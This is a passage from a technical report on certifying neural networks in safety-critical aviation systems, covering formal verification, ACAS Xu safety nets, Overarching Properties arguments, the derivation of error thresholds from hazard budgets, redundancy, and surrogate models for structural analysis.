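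The researchers could not tell whether the share of proved images fell sharply between one step and two because most images have a version that fools the network, because the training was poor or because the bounds were too wide. The more precise method proved more than twice as many images at two steps, so wide bounds are at least part of the reason. The last row is more encouraging. When the calculation varied only the pixels that a real disturbance would affect, half of the images tolerated any brightness on those pixels. The weakness is that the share was 68% for one class but only 25% for the other.

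When the researchers retrained the crater network on fewer and fewer of its roughly 1,000 training images, accuracy swung by up to 20 percentage points in both directions. It dropped sharply when they had removed about 10% of the images and recovered at about 12%. The images whose removal caused the drop mostly showed craters from straight above, and those whose removal caused the recovery mostly showed craters at a slant. The network had apparently learned two kinds of crater, and the second removal restored the balance between them.

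Removing a single recording from each class also moved the test accuracy of a heartbeat classifier by about 10 points up or down, although it was trained on up to 50,000 recordings per class. One recording in 50,000 can hardly matter that much, so random differences between training runs probably caused most of the swing. A team can check this by first retraining several times on unchanged data. The stability analysis also exposed several mislabelled recordings, whose classification had become unstable under small changes.

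The aviation cases were much harder. The dent detector has more than 21 million parameters, and its original activation function took a lot of computation to analyse, so the researchers switched to a simpler one and retrained the network. On a small test set, average precision (a score that combines missed dents and false alarms) rose from 52% to 80% for one kind of dent but fell from 67% to 15% for the other. They then analysed the retrained network on 48 photographs, allowing each pixel in and around a detected defect to vary by about one step. Every detection stayed stable, including the wrong ones. For larger changes, the bounds were too wide to be useful. The proof covers only tiny changes, and the retrained network is unfit for use because it misses most dents of one kind.

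Ordinary testing of the original detector was more useful. The researchers blurred, brightened or added noise to 522 photographs at increasing strengths. Blur soon ruined detection of one kind of dent, and the score for the other dropped to about 30% before levelling off. The researchers recommend plotting performance against the strength of the disturbance and asking an expert at what strength the images stop being realistic. Without that judgement, it is unclear whether a failure under heavy blur is a defect or the result of a condition outside the ODD.

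The researchers could not apply LM-11 to speech recognition. The large model did not fit into the memory of the project's graphics processor, and one training run on ordinary processors would have taken an estimated 2,000 days. A smaller version, with 95 million parameters instead of 317 million, trained in 10 hours on 10,000 samples but got essentially every word wrong. The researchers point out that an auditor repeating an applicant's LM-11 analysis might need the same computers. For the largest models, the objective may be practical only for the final fine-tuning, as it was for the dent detector.

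### ACAS Xu and the tables it replaces

Formal methods work better on networks with few inputs. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which uses a table that scores each possible advisory in every situation. The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, and a horizontal table with about 180 times fewer entries still exceeds 2 GB, while GE's latest flight management computers have 512 MB of memory. Researchers have therefore trained small networks to imitate the table, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reviews what others have since proved about these networks.

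In 2017, a solver called Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks. One such property might be that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. But the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network, and proving ten properties does not show that a network agrees with the whole table. Later researchers used reachability analysis, which calculates all the positions two aircraft could reach if the pilot follows the network's advice. With it they proved that two simplified open-source systems avoid collisions, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. A comparison of verification methods on collision avoidance found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

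In a 2021 study, a team led by Mathieu Damour tried to make the system agree fully with the table. The team divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used bounds like those in the two-neuron example to check whether the network's possible advice in each box matched the table. Where the check failed, the system would use the table's entries instead. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time, and the stored exceptions took less than 0.2 MB. But the networks took 122 to 218 MB, and the study covered only one pair of speeds and only the moment of closest approach.

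### Safety nets

Damour's team called this combination of a network and stored exceptions a safety net. In 2026, researchers at DLR published the first version that others can reproduce, for HCAS and VCAS. They built it as follows:

1. Train the network on every point of the table's grid.
2. Run the finished network on every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store each point where they differ, together with the correct advice, in a small exceptions table.
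4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest grid point and look it up among the exceptions. If it is there, use the stored advice. Otherwise, ask the network.

The system then matches the original table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only makes the exceptions table longer. The usual separation of training and test data does not apply, because the network is trained on every grid point and its task is to memorise the table.

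| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exceptions table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 0.02 ms | 0.05 ms |

Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. The system needs new advice only once per second, so the networks should be fast enough even on a much slower aircraft computer.

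The DLR researchers compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, and report savings of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. This comparison overstates the savings because HCAS and VCAS are far smaller problems, with about 2.2 million and 36.5 million grid points. A plain list with one byte of advice per point, in a fixed order, would give the same answers without a network and take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, but a plain list with half a byte per point would be even smaller.

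Any real saving would have to be made on the full-scale system. HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the full ACAS Xu must handle speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The researchers estimate that each part of the full system would have about 1.2 billion grid points, and they warn against treating their figures as the size of a certified system.

The guarantee also covers only the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the direction to the intruder. If these are evenly spaced, they are 9° apart, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5°. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points, so between points the safety net's advice may differ from that of the tables. Damour's boxes cover the space between points, and the DLR researchers leave a similar extension to future work.

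They list LM-12 and LM-13 among the objectives that the exhaustive comparison satisfies, which seems too generous for LM-12. If the table recommends a left turn at one grid point and a right turn at the next, a little sensor noise can flip the advice, and the safety net will reproduce the flip. The comparison proves that the network is as stable as the table, so the applicant still has to show that the table is stable enough. Their argument is much stronger for LM-10, the test against requirements, because the table is the requirement and they have checked every entry.

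The method works only for surrogate models whose possible inputs are few enough to list in full. It might work for the cruise adviser, but not for a runway detector.

### The Overarching Properties

Where no table defines the right answer, an applicant needs some other way to argue that a component does nothing dangerous that nobody asked for. One candidate is the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. The applicant argues that a product has three properties:

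- **Intent:** the written definition of the intended behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people actually want. If nobody wrote down that the cruise adviser must respect the airplane's weight, this fails even if the software follows its definition perfectly.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**, also called acceptability: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact on safety.

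Innocuity is manageable in a conventional program. If the cruise adviser contains an old routine for another type of airplane, tracing will reveal it because no requirement leads to it, and structural coverage will reveal it because no test reaches it. The team can then delete the routine or show that it can never run.

A network contains no such routine, because the same weights produce all of its advice. On a literal reading of the property, a network that needs all its weights for the intended behaviour has no unrequired parts and passes automatically, however it behaves on unusual inputs, but if no weight can be traced to a particular requirement, the applicant has to show that the whole network is harmless.

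Luettig and colleagues avoid this by looking for causes of unintended behaviour instead of parts. They list instability, poor generalisation, inputs from outside the training distribution, data drift, and gaps in the data or the ODD. The applicant argues that each cause is under control, for example by testing the model with noise and explaining every outlier. Luettig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure the list is complete, which is a weakness of the approach.

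### The ADIMA study

They tried this on ADIMA, the system that recognises which lamp is wired to an aircraft computer. The computer applies a series of currents to a device and records the voltages, and a small network classifies the resulting curve as a red, yellow, green or blue LED. The data came from 20 LEDs of each colour, each measured 20 times. The network classified all the training and validation curves correctly.

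The model also classified electric motors and empty sockets as LEDs every time, usually with about 100% confidence. It has no output for "none of these", so it assigns every input to one of the LED colours. Its four outputs always add up to 100%. Its confidence therefore compares the colours with each other and does not indicate whether the device is an LED.

The team tried several ways of detecting unfamiliar devices, such as adding a "garbage" class, and found them unreliable. What worked was an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the curve to two numbers and then tries to rebuild it. It has learned to rebuild only LED curves, so a large error means that the device is unfamiliar. Typical errors were:

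| Device | Typical reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| Intact LED | 0.00006 |
| Aged LED that still works | 0.0001 |
| Broken LED | 0.001 |
| Unknown device, such as a motor | 0.1 |
| Empty socket | 10 |

The system runs the autoencoder first and passes a curve to the classifier only if the autoencoder's error is small. The errors for LEDs and motors are so far apart that this check separates them easily. The errors for intact and aged LEDs differ by less than a factor of two, and the autoencoder mistook 14% of new LEDs for aged ones and 16.5% of aged LEDs for new ones. The system requirement allows 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives in judging an LED's health. The team accepted the results anyway, partly because aged LEDs still work. That may be sensible, but a certification team would probably want the requirement changed first, with the safety assessors' agreement.

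The extra data for the temperature tests included a different type of green LED whose curve resembles that of a blue one. The classifier labelled it blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it because the curve was normal for a blue LED. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs cannot detect an unfamiliar device that produces a familiar signal. Kaakai and colleagues would call this a novelty, and only another measurement could reveal it.

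For emergency lighting, which is at level A, Luettig and colleagues then wrote out the argument for all three properties as a tree of claims, with test results and documents at the ends of the branches. They marked the doubts that their evidence could not remove as "defeaters". Nobody could show that the list of ODD parameters was complete or say which method would be sufficient to check it. There was no measure of how much test data was enough. The team also could not show that it had considered every kind of device someone might plug in, or every source of unintended behaviour.

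The study also compared the project with EASA's objectives and found that it did not cover some of them, including LM-11, although retraining a network with one small hidden layer takes little time. EASA does not require LM-11 for cabin lighting at level D, but it would for emergency lighting.

An applicant using the Overarching Properties can choose evidence that suits the product, whereas EASA's objectives are largely the same for every level. However, the authority first has to accept the applicant's argument itself. The ADIMA exercise identified the gaps precisely, most of them in intent, but did not close them. For learned components, innocuity may depend mainly on intent, because a team can recognise behaviour as unintended only if it has stated clearly enough what it intended.

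## Setting acceptance thresholds from system safety requirements

A statement of intent for a learned component has to include how often the component may be wrong. The 3% limit on mean error that Valot and colleagues set for their helicopter weight estimator was not derived from a hazard. To derive a limit that way, engineers would have to start from the allowable rate of a failure condition and work down to the errors the model may make.

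### What accuracy, recall and mean error leave out

Suppose a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft analyses one image per second. An intruder on a dangerous course appears once every 100 flight hours and is visible for ten seconds while there is still time to avoid it. In 100 hours the detector receives 360,000 images, and only ten show the intruder, so a detector that never reports anything is right on 99.997% of the images.

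Recall is the share of intruder images in which the detector finds the intruder, so the silent detector scores 0%. But a detector that reports traffic in every image scores 100%. Even one false alarm per 1,000 empty images would give pilots 360 false alarms for each real encounter, and they would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Recall also weights all misses equally. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculated how much each miss adds to the collision risk in a simulated system that finds intruders by camera and commands climbs and descents. A miss matters most when there is just enough time to avoid a collision, and hardly at all once one is unavoidable. They then trained a detector with extra images of the critical situations and a penalty for risky misses. In 1,000 simulated encounters, this detector resulted in 37% fewer near mid-air collisions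 than one trained in the usual way. Adding only the extra images resulted in 33% fewer.

Mean error has a similar weakness, because it ignores direction. In a simpler test, Corso and colleagues used a camera and a network to balance a pendulum. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, estimates of 0.4 and 0 are equally wrong, but the controller pushes the pendulum back toward upright in the first case and does nothing as it keeps falling in the second. Penalising the risky errors in training raised the average time before the pendulum fell from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. The helicopter estimator probably has the same asymmetry, since crews now overestimate the weight on purpose.

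### From flight hours to encounters

Safety budgets limit events per flight hour, whereas testers count errors per image or per encounter. The link between them is exposure, the number of times per hour that the aircraft needs the function:

allowed miss probability per encounter = budget per hour / encounters per hour

Suppose the safety assessors class a missed intruder as a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the aircraft has one relevant encounter per 100 hours, the system may miss at most one encounter in 1,000 (10⁻⁵ / 0.01 = 10⁻³). By the 3/n rule, the team can show that the system meets this limit with about 3,000 independent encounters and no misses. Collecting these in ordinary service would take about 300,000 flight hours, so the team would have to stage or simulate most of them.

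The exposure estimate matters as much as the detector. If a dangerous intruder appears every 20 hours, the allowed miss probability falls to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the team needs 15,000 encounters. The camera, computer and display can also fail, so the detector can use only part of the total allowed failure probability. If the other parts use half of it, the team needs twice as many encounters.

Converting a failure limit from per flight hour to per approach can introduce an unstated assumption about how often the airplane makes approaches. In a notional hazard table, Durand and colleagues classify failure to detect a runway as major and allow a rate of 10⁻⁴ per approach. That equals 10⁻⁵ per flight hour only if the airplane averages one approach every ten flight hours.

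### From images to encounters

Suppose the detector sees each intruder in ten images and has a 10% chance of missing it in each. If the system warns the pilot when the detector finds the intruder in at least one image, the system fails to warn only if the detector misses the intruder in all ten.

If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the intruder in all ten images is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, ten million times lower than the budget allows. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds the intruder either in every image or in none, the probability is 10%, a hundred times higher than the budget allows. The per-image miss rate is 10% in both cases, so it is not enough on its own to determine whether the system is safe enough.

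Real detectors fall between these extremes, but even a little correlation between misses can push the system over its limit for missed encounters. Suppose glare hides the intruder throughout one encounter in 100, and in all other encounters the detector misses 9.1% of the images independently. The per-image miss rate is still 10%, but the system now misses 1% of encounters, ten times the limit, and nearly all of those involve glare. Halving the 9.1% would cut the per-image miss rate to about 5.5% but barely reduce the number of missed encounters.

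### A derivation step by step

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the requirements for a neural network from a safety budget, using the example of an emergency braking system that watches for "No Entry" signs while an airplane taxis. The system can alert the crew and brake by itself, but Pai considers only the alert.

1. **Classify the failure.** Pilots still look for the signs themselves, so a missing alert is a minor condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
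2. **Give the detector a share.** Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can cause the condition, to divide the limit. Pai keeps the share from an earlier assessment, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and halves it because an average flight passes two such signs. This leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.
3. **Count the images.** The detector can recognise a sign from at most 85 metres. At 30 knots, the airplane covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 while it brakes. The remaining 19 metres take 1.2 seconds, or 12 images at ten per second.
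4. **Choose a confirmation rule.** The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images. It fails if the network misses 7 or more.
5. **Solve for the per-image miss probability p.** If misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. It equals the budget when p is about 0.124. Pai requires at most 0.1, which brings the probability of failure down to 5 × 10⁻⁵.
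6. **Size the test.** The measured miss rate must be at most 0.1 and the true one at most 0.124. Pai allows half of the difference, 0.012, as the error of the measurement, with a probability of 10⁻³ that the error is larger. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which together limit the chance of a larger error, then require at least 26,393 independent images.

The last figure is pessimistic because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution. Pai notes that a normal approximation would need fewer images, and the standard formula gives about 6,800.

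Step 2 departs from normal practice because fault trees usually contain only hardware failures, which occur at random. A frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image. But the airplane encounters images in an unpredictable order, so Pai defines the network's failure probability as the combined probability of all the images it gets wrong. Unlike ordinary software, the network then has a failure rate that engineers can enter in the tree. The rate is valid only while the mix of images stays the same.

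A looser confirmation rule tolerates more missed detections but also confirms more signs that are not there. If the system needed to detect the sign in 5 of the 12 images, the network could miss it in about 17% of images, compared with about 8% if the system needed 7. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that ignoring them makes the requirements too optimistic.

### Does the derivation survive correlated images?

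Pai concedes that twelve images taken within 1.2 seconds are not independent, but argues that the calculation only sets the requirements, which the team must then verify on realistic image sequences. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best and the worst systematic behaviour, so any system that meets the requirements will meet the budget.

A network can meet the per-image requirement and still cause the system to exceed its failure budget if its misses occur in groups. A network that misses 10% of images misses an average of 1.2 out of 12. If its misses come in groups of seven, the system fails in 1.2/7, or 17%, of taxi operations, more than 800 times the budget. The network would still pass a test on 26,393 unrelated images.

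Another of Pai's requirements does protect the budget, because it directly limits failures per taxi operation. Showing that this figure is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 15,000 independent sign encounters without a failure. The per-image figure gives the people who train the network a target they can measure every day, but it cannot replace the test on whole encounters.

Simulation is another way to derive thresholds. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) describe an aircraft detector by its field of view and two parameters that set how quickly its detection probability falls with distance. They simulate encounters for many combinations of these values and keep those for which the probability of a near mid-air collision stays below a limit. These combinations form a region of acceptable designs, so a team can accept a narrower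 field of view in exchange for a longer range.

Checking every combination required simulating 10,000 encounters at each of 3,528 settings. Katz and colleagues reduced the effort by sharing results between neighbouring settings. Their limit was a collision probability of 0.3 per encounter, which is acceptable for a demonstration but far too high for certification. At a limit of 10⁻³, 10,000 encounters would produce only about ten collisions, and chance would shift the estimate by about 30%. The simulated detector must also miss several times in a row, as a real one does, or the simulation will repeat the error of the calculation that treats misses as independent.

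### Redundancy

A system with two detectors that warns the pilot if either finds the intruder fails only when both miss. Let p be the miss probability of each and ρ the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, a study on automated driving, give the probability that both miss as approximately

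ρ × p + p²

For the budget of 10⁻³ per encounter, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Allowed miss probability of each detector | Encounters without a miss to show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 95 |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 111 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 330 |
| 0.6 | 0.17% | 1,800 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,000 |

If detectors failed independently, each would need only about 100 test encounters instead of 3,000, but neural networks tend to fail on the same inputs. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. When both networks in a pair used the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Different architectures and starting weights barely changed the correlation, while separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. A training penalty could reduce it to zero, but it also made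 the networks worse.

These are toy tasks, so the values may differ for aircraft cameras. The more general difficulty is that a team has to show the correlation is low. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Redundancy can still make a system safer, but the team cannot take credit for independence it has only assumed.

### A monitor that compares two networks

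Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, use two networks to build a level C system from level D parts. The system reads airport signs and could trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking. Different people developed the two networks, using different architectures, programming languages, training software and flight simulators to generate the training images. The requirements also call for different hardware and separate verification teams.

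A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and withholds the result if they disagree about the type of sign or if their boxes overlap too little. Dmitriev and colleagues set the minimum intersection over union at 0.32 so that the system would give a result more than 95% of the time. Two boxes of equal size reach 0.32 when they share just under half of their area. The authors therefore based the threshold on how often the system may withhold a result, and did not calculate how wrong an accepted result may be.

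The study analysed 23 additional level C objectives, meeting 14 directly and covering four by testing the network instead of the code on the aircraft computer. It justified the other five, including objectives on tracing and structural coverage, by the architecture. This justification holds only if the networks fail independently. The study measured how far their bounding boxes diverge, which does not show how often both networks miss the same sign. Both data sets also follow the same list of three airports and four kinds of weather, so a condition missing from the list is missing from both.

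Requiring two networks to agree reduces wrong answers but increases missing ones. If each network independently misses 3% of the signs, the pair gives no answer for about 6%. This helps when the hazard is a false reading but increases the risk when the hazard is a missed "No Entry" sign. With three networks and a two-out-of-three vote, the same independent miss rate would leave about 0.3% of signs missed, and the vote would still filter out most false readings.

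A monitor can use output checks and other navigation sources instead of a second network. Durand and colleagues check the runway detector's output for low confidence, impossible geometry and sudden jumps in position, and compare it with satellite navigation and the airport's landing signals. These sources are more credibly independent than a second network because glare does not affect a radio receiver. When their detector fell short of its target, they also suggested using it only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better. The aircraft would then have to rely on the other sources until that point. The team would need new test data for the smaller domain, because it chose the boundary after seeing where the detector failed.

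The safety nets described earlier avoid assuming independence, but only for small problems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a literature review that concludes that no single method is sufficient at every level of criticality.

### The pilot's share

Pilots can also help meet the budget. If the traffic detector misses 1% of intruders and the pilot independently overlooks 10%, the chance that both miss an intruder is 0.1%, which meets the budget of 10⁻³. But pilots and cameras both perform worse in haze, so their misses are not independent. If one encounter in ten takes place in haze, where the detector misses 8% of intruders and the pilot 80%, and both do much better in clear air, so that their averages remain 1% and 10%, the chance that both miss an intruder rises to about 0.64%, six times the budget.

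Pilots who have flown for months with a good detector may also come to rely on it and look outside less often, so the 10% should come from trials with pilots who are used to the system.

A team must also avoid taking credit for the crew twice. In Pai's example, a missing alert is only a minor condition because the crew is watching for signs. The team cannot also multiply the network's miss probability by the crew's miss probability, because it has already used the crew to lower the severity.

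### Adding the evidence up to a score

A different proposal replaces separate thresholds with a total. Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, give every activity in a project a score from 0 to 100, based on manual reviews and the share of automated checks it passes. They combine the scores in two stages:

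process score = sum of (activity weight × activity score)

final score S = sum of (process weight × process score)

The weights depend on the system's criticality, its autonomy, the complexity of the model and other "contextual factors". A final score of 90 or more means "optimal" assurance, 80 to 90 "strong", 70 to 80 "moderate" and 60 to 70 "limited". Anything below 60 is "insufficient".

Their case study is Air Sight, a network that recognises military and civilian vehicles from a surveillance aircraft:

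| Process | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 78.2 | 0.30 | 23.5 |
| Verification and validation | 90.0 | 0.35 | 31.5 |
| Quality assurance | 52.5 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Configuration management | 61.5 | 0.15 | 9.2 |
| Final score | | | 74.7 |

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that Air Sight has moderate assurance and meets level D of DO-178C. On their own scale, however, quality assurance is insufficient overall and in each of its three activities: in-service monitoring (55), usability (52) and audits (50). The total score does not show this because good verification results raise it.

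Even with a quality assurance score of zero, the total would be 64.2, which still counts as limited assurance. Model performance has a weight of 0.25 within verification, so a zero for performance, from a network that recognised nothing, would lower the total by only 8.3 points, to 66.4. Under DO-178C, by contrast, an applicant cannot make up for missing tests with excellent documents.

The proposal is somewhat useful as a summary because the table shows at a glance where a project is weak. A team could keep it but set a minimum for every activity, and use the total only to rank projects that meet every minimum. The minimum for model performance would still have to be derived from a hazard. Sridhar and colleagues also propose that operators need to recertify only when the data or the model's predictions drift by 30%. They give no safety calculation for that threshold, which would also have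 to be derived from a hazard.

### What level D permits

The runway sign system began as a level D design. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel describe a version that reads signs aloud to the pilot. The pilot can still see the signs and controls the airplane, so a failure has little effect. They compare the project with 11 development and verification objectives for level D and conclude that a team can meet all the applicable ones. They treat the training images as part of the software's requirements and check them by peer review. The two hardest problems, tracing to source code and structural coverage, do not arise at level D.

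The network had to reach a precision of 95%, and its developers say they chose the numbers in their system requirements arbitrarily. They define precision as correct detections divided by the number of real signs, which is usually called recall, so false alarms do not lower the score. On a separate set of images with poor light or visibility, the network passes if it either reads the sign correctly or reports nothing, so a network that never reports anything would score 100% on that set.

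The data were also limited to 500 simulated images, 30% of them used for testing, and about 50 real images taken from online videos. The combined result was above 99%. But even if the network found the sign in all 50 real images, the 3/n rule would show only that the miss rate was below about 6%, not quite enough to demonstrate 95% detection. The team also reviewed the failures on the test images, added training data and tested again several times, so the test set no longer gave an independent measure of performance.

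None of this violates a level D objective, and it may be enough for a system that reads aloud what the pilot can see. Because the FAA asks for no probability calculation here, the team does not have to justify 95%. Pai derives a lower figure for a similar function, 90% per image, but also limits failures per taxi operation, which the case study does not. The danger is that the result will be reused. Dmitriev and colleagues describe the same network in a safety monitor at level C and in a self-taxiing airplane at level B or A, where no pilot would be there to catch the errors allowed by an arbitrary threshold.

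## Learned models in structures, manufacturing, spacecraft and road vehicles

Runway and traffic detectors are software, so their certification starts from software standards. Certification of an airplane's structure follows an older practice of breaking physical parts, and companies now train models to predict the results of those tests. The airframe must carry 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, and engineers must show this for thousands of places and load cases. The probability budgets per flight hour do not apply to it.

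### The building-block approach

Engineers cannot test a complete wing under every load it may meet, so they run many cheap tests on small pieces and a few expensive tests on large ones, and connect the results by calculation. The FAA's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009) and EASA's *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure*, which share their technical content, accept this building-block approach as one way to show compliance for composite aircraft.

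| Level | Example for a wing | What the tests supply | Typical number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | Flat strip of laminate | Strength, stiffness and their scatter | Hundreds or thousands |
| Element | One stiffener or bolted joint | One failure mode at a time | Dozens to hundreds |
| Subcomponent | Spar, or panel with several stiffeners | Effects of parts on each other | A few to dozens |
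| Full structure | Complete wing or airplane | Internal loads, deflections, unexpected failures | One or two |

Testing three laminates with five kinds of test, at three combinations of temperature and humidity, requires 810 coupons if each case has 18 samples. According to CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 1*, the expense is worthwhile because coupon tests control variation in material and process and reduce the number of tests needed at higher levels.

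Before each test, engineers predict the result with a structural model, usually a finite element model, which divides the part into small pieces and solves the equations of mechanics for them. If a panel that is predicted to buckle at 100 kilonewtons buckles at 80, they correct the model before relying on it at the next level. CompositesWorld's *Crashworthiness testing of composites* describes the same practice for crash tests, where engineers also use the results to validate the model's input parameters.

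A finite element model can go from coupon to wing because the same equations hold at every size. A network trained on coupons has no such basis for predicting how a wing will fail, and the full-scale tests that would provide the training data are the rarest. A learned model is therefore easiest to use as a fast approximation of the structural calculation. EASA's exception for surrogate models lets the team test the model on labels from the calculation, provided physical tests show that the calculation is right.

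### Ten steps for predicting reserve factors

*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), by a team from Airbus and the Polytechnic University of Madrid, describes such a surrogate and a way to validate it. The network covers a fuselage, whose thin skin is stiffened by stringers along its length and frames around its circumference. From 26 inputs, mostly loads and details of the manoeuvre, it predicts reserve factors for six kinds of failure, such as buckling. A reserve factor is normally the load a part can carry divided by the load it has to carry, but the study uses a logarithmic scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5 (very low risk).

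| Step | What the team does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | Spread cases over the input space; encode positions on the fuselage; scale inputs using training data only | 26 inputs |
| 2. Split | Check that test points are neither isolated nor near-copies of training points | More than 95% valid |
| 3. Training | Choose the network, the loss and the training time | Squared error, with a penalty on large weights |
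| 4. Overall error | Compute averages and R² on the test set | R² of 0.999 for one failure mode |
| 5. Error distribution | Fit curves to the errors and look for extremes | Normal curve fails |
| 6. Errors by input | Look for places or loads with larger errors | Four stringers stand out |
| 7. Errors by output | Compare errors at low and high reserve factors | Errors grow with the reserve factor |
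| 8. Explanation | Shuffle one input at a time and see how much worse the model gets | Three inputs dominate |
| 9. Improvement | Add data, change the loss or limit the model's domain | Options, without a before-and-after result |
| 10. Uncertainty | Attach an interval to every prediction | About 95% of true values inside |

The most original step is the check on the split between training and test data. The team groups the data by their categories, mainly frame and stringer, which gives about 800 groups. The split fails if more than 5% of the test points belong to groups that the training set lacks, and a chi-square test compares how the two sets spread over the groups. The team then measures the distance from each test point to the nearest training point in its group and compares it with the distances between neighbouring training points. A test point is valid if its distance falls in the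 middle 95% of those distances. Points further away are isolated, and closer ones are almost copies of training points. At least 95% of test points have to be valid.

This check takes little computation to look for leakage in 26 dimensions, but its pass mark is odd. If test and training points come from the same distribution, about 95% of the test points will be valid on average, so an ideal random split would pass only about half the time. The check also cannot detect conditions missing from the whole database, such as crosswind landings. It looks for copies only within a group. One manoeuvre loads every part of the fuselage at once, so its loads at one frame could be in the training set and its loads at the next frame in the test set, and the check would not detect this.

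The model achieved an R² of 0.999 on about a million test points but still made some large errors. Most errors were below 0.01, but very large ones in either direction were more common than normal or Laplace distributions predicted, and much less common than a Cauchy distribution predicted. Only the four-parameter Johnson's SU distribution passed the goodness-of-fit test. The direction of the errors matters because overestimating the reserve factor can make a weak panel look safe.

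The fifth percentile of the errors was −0.0432, and bootstrapping put it between −0.0548 and −0.0353. Lacasa and colleagues took the midpoint, −0.045, as the lower end of an interval meant to hold the true value at least 90% of the time. The true percentile may well lie below that midpoint, so "at least" isn't justified. The cautious choice is −0.0548, and they mention using the outer bounds as an option in step 10.

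Steps 6 and 7 are the most useful for an engineer because they show which stringers need more data. They also show that a simple check can miss a problem. The error had no linear trend with one of the loads (p = 0.59), but when the team divided that load into bins, the average error differed between them (p = 0.01). Repeating this for every combination of inputs is impractical because 26 inputs have about 67 million subsets, so the team relies on experts and step 8 to choose which ones to test.

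One suggestion in step 9 is to train on relative error. An error of 0.05 then counts as 10% at a reserve factor of 0.5 but about 1% at 4, so training gives more weight to errors on weak panels. The penalty is still the same whether a prediction is too high or too low, and a heavier penalty for high predictions would match the hazard better.

### Where the intervals go wrong

For each failure mode, the team builds 28 intervals: one from all the errors, one that depends on the reserve factor, and one for each input. It suggests using the part that all 28 have in common and calls this the most conservative approach, but it is the least conservative. If one interval runs from 1.90 to 2.10 and another from 1.95 to 2.15, the common part runs from 1.95 to 2.10 and excludes a true value of 1.92, which the first interval contains. If each of the 28 intervals contained the true value 95% of the time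 and missed independently, all of them would contain it only 24% of the time (0.95²⁸). Real misses overlap, so the figure would be higher, but it cannot exceed 95%. A conservative interval would run from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end.

Structural engineers also tend to want more than 95% coverage. For the most critical parts, they choose a strength value that they are 95% confident 99% of the material exceeds. A two-sided 95% prediction interval leaves about 2.5% of the true values on the dangerous side, or 25,000 per million predictions.

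A later paper by some of the same people, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025), describes another weakness. The usual guarantee of conformal prediction holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a team has only one. This matters when the team wants a separate interval for each region of the aircraft and some regions have little data.

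Suppose a region has 19 calibration points and the team uses the largest error among them as its limit. Averaged over many such sets, the limit covers 95% of new cases. But the chance that this team's limit covers less than 95% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, and the chance that it covers less than 90% is 14%. With 59 points, the team can be 95% confident of covering at least 95%. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose this second kind of guarantee, which applies to the specific predictor in use, and provide software for it. The 800 groups in the fuselage example would need at least 47,200 calibration points, evenly spread. That is feasible with a fast simulation, but not if each point requires breaking a panel. Even with that many points, about 40 of the 800 groups could fall short of 95% coverage.

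### Fatigue and landing gear

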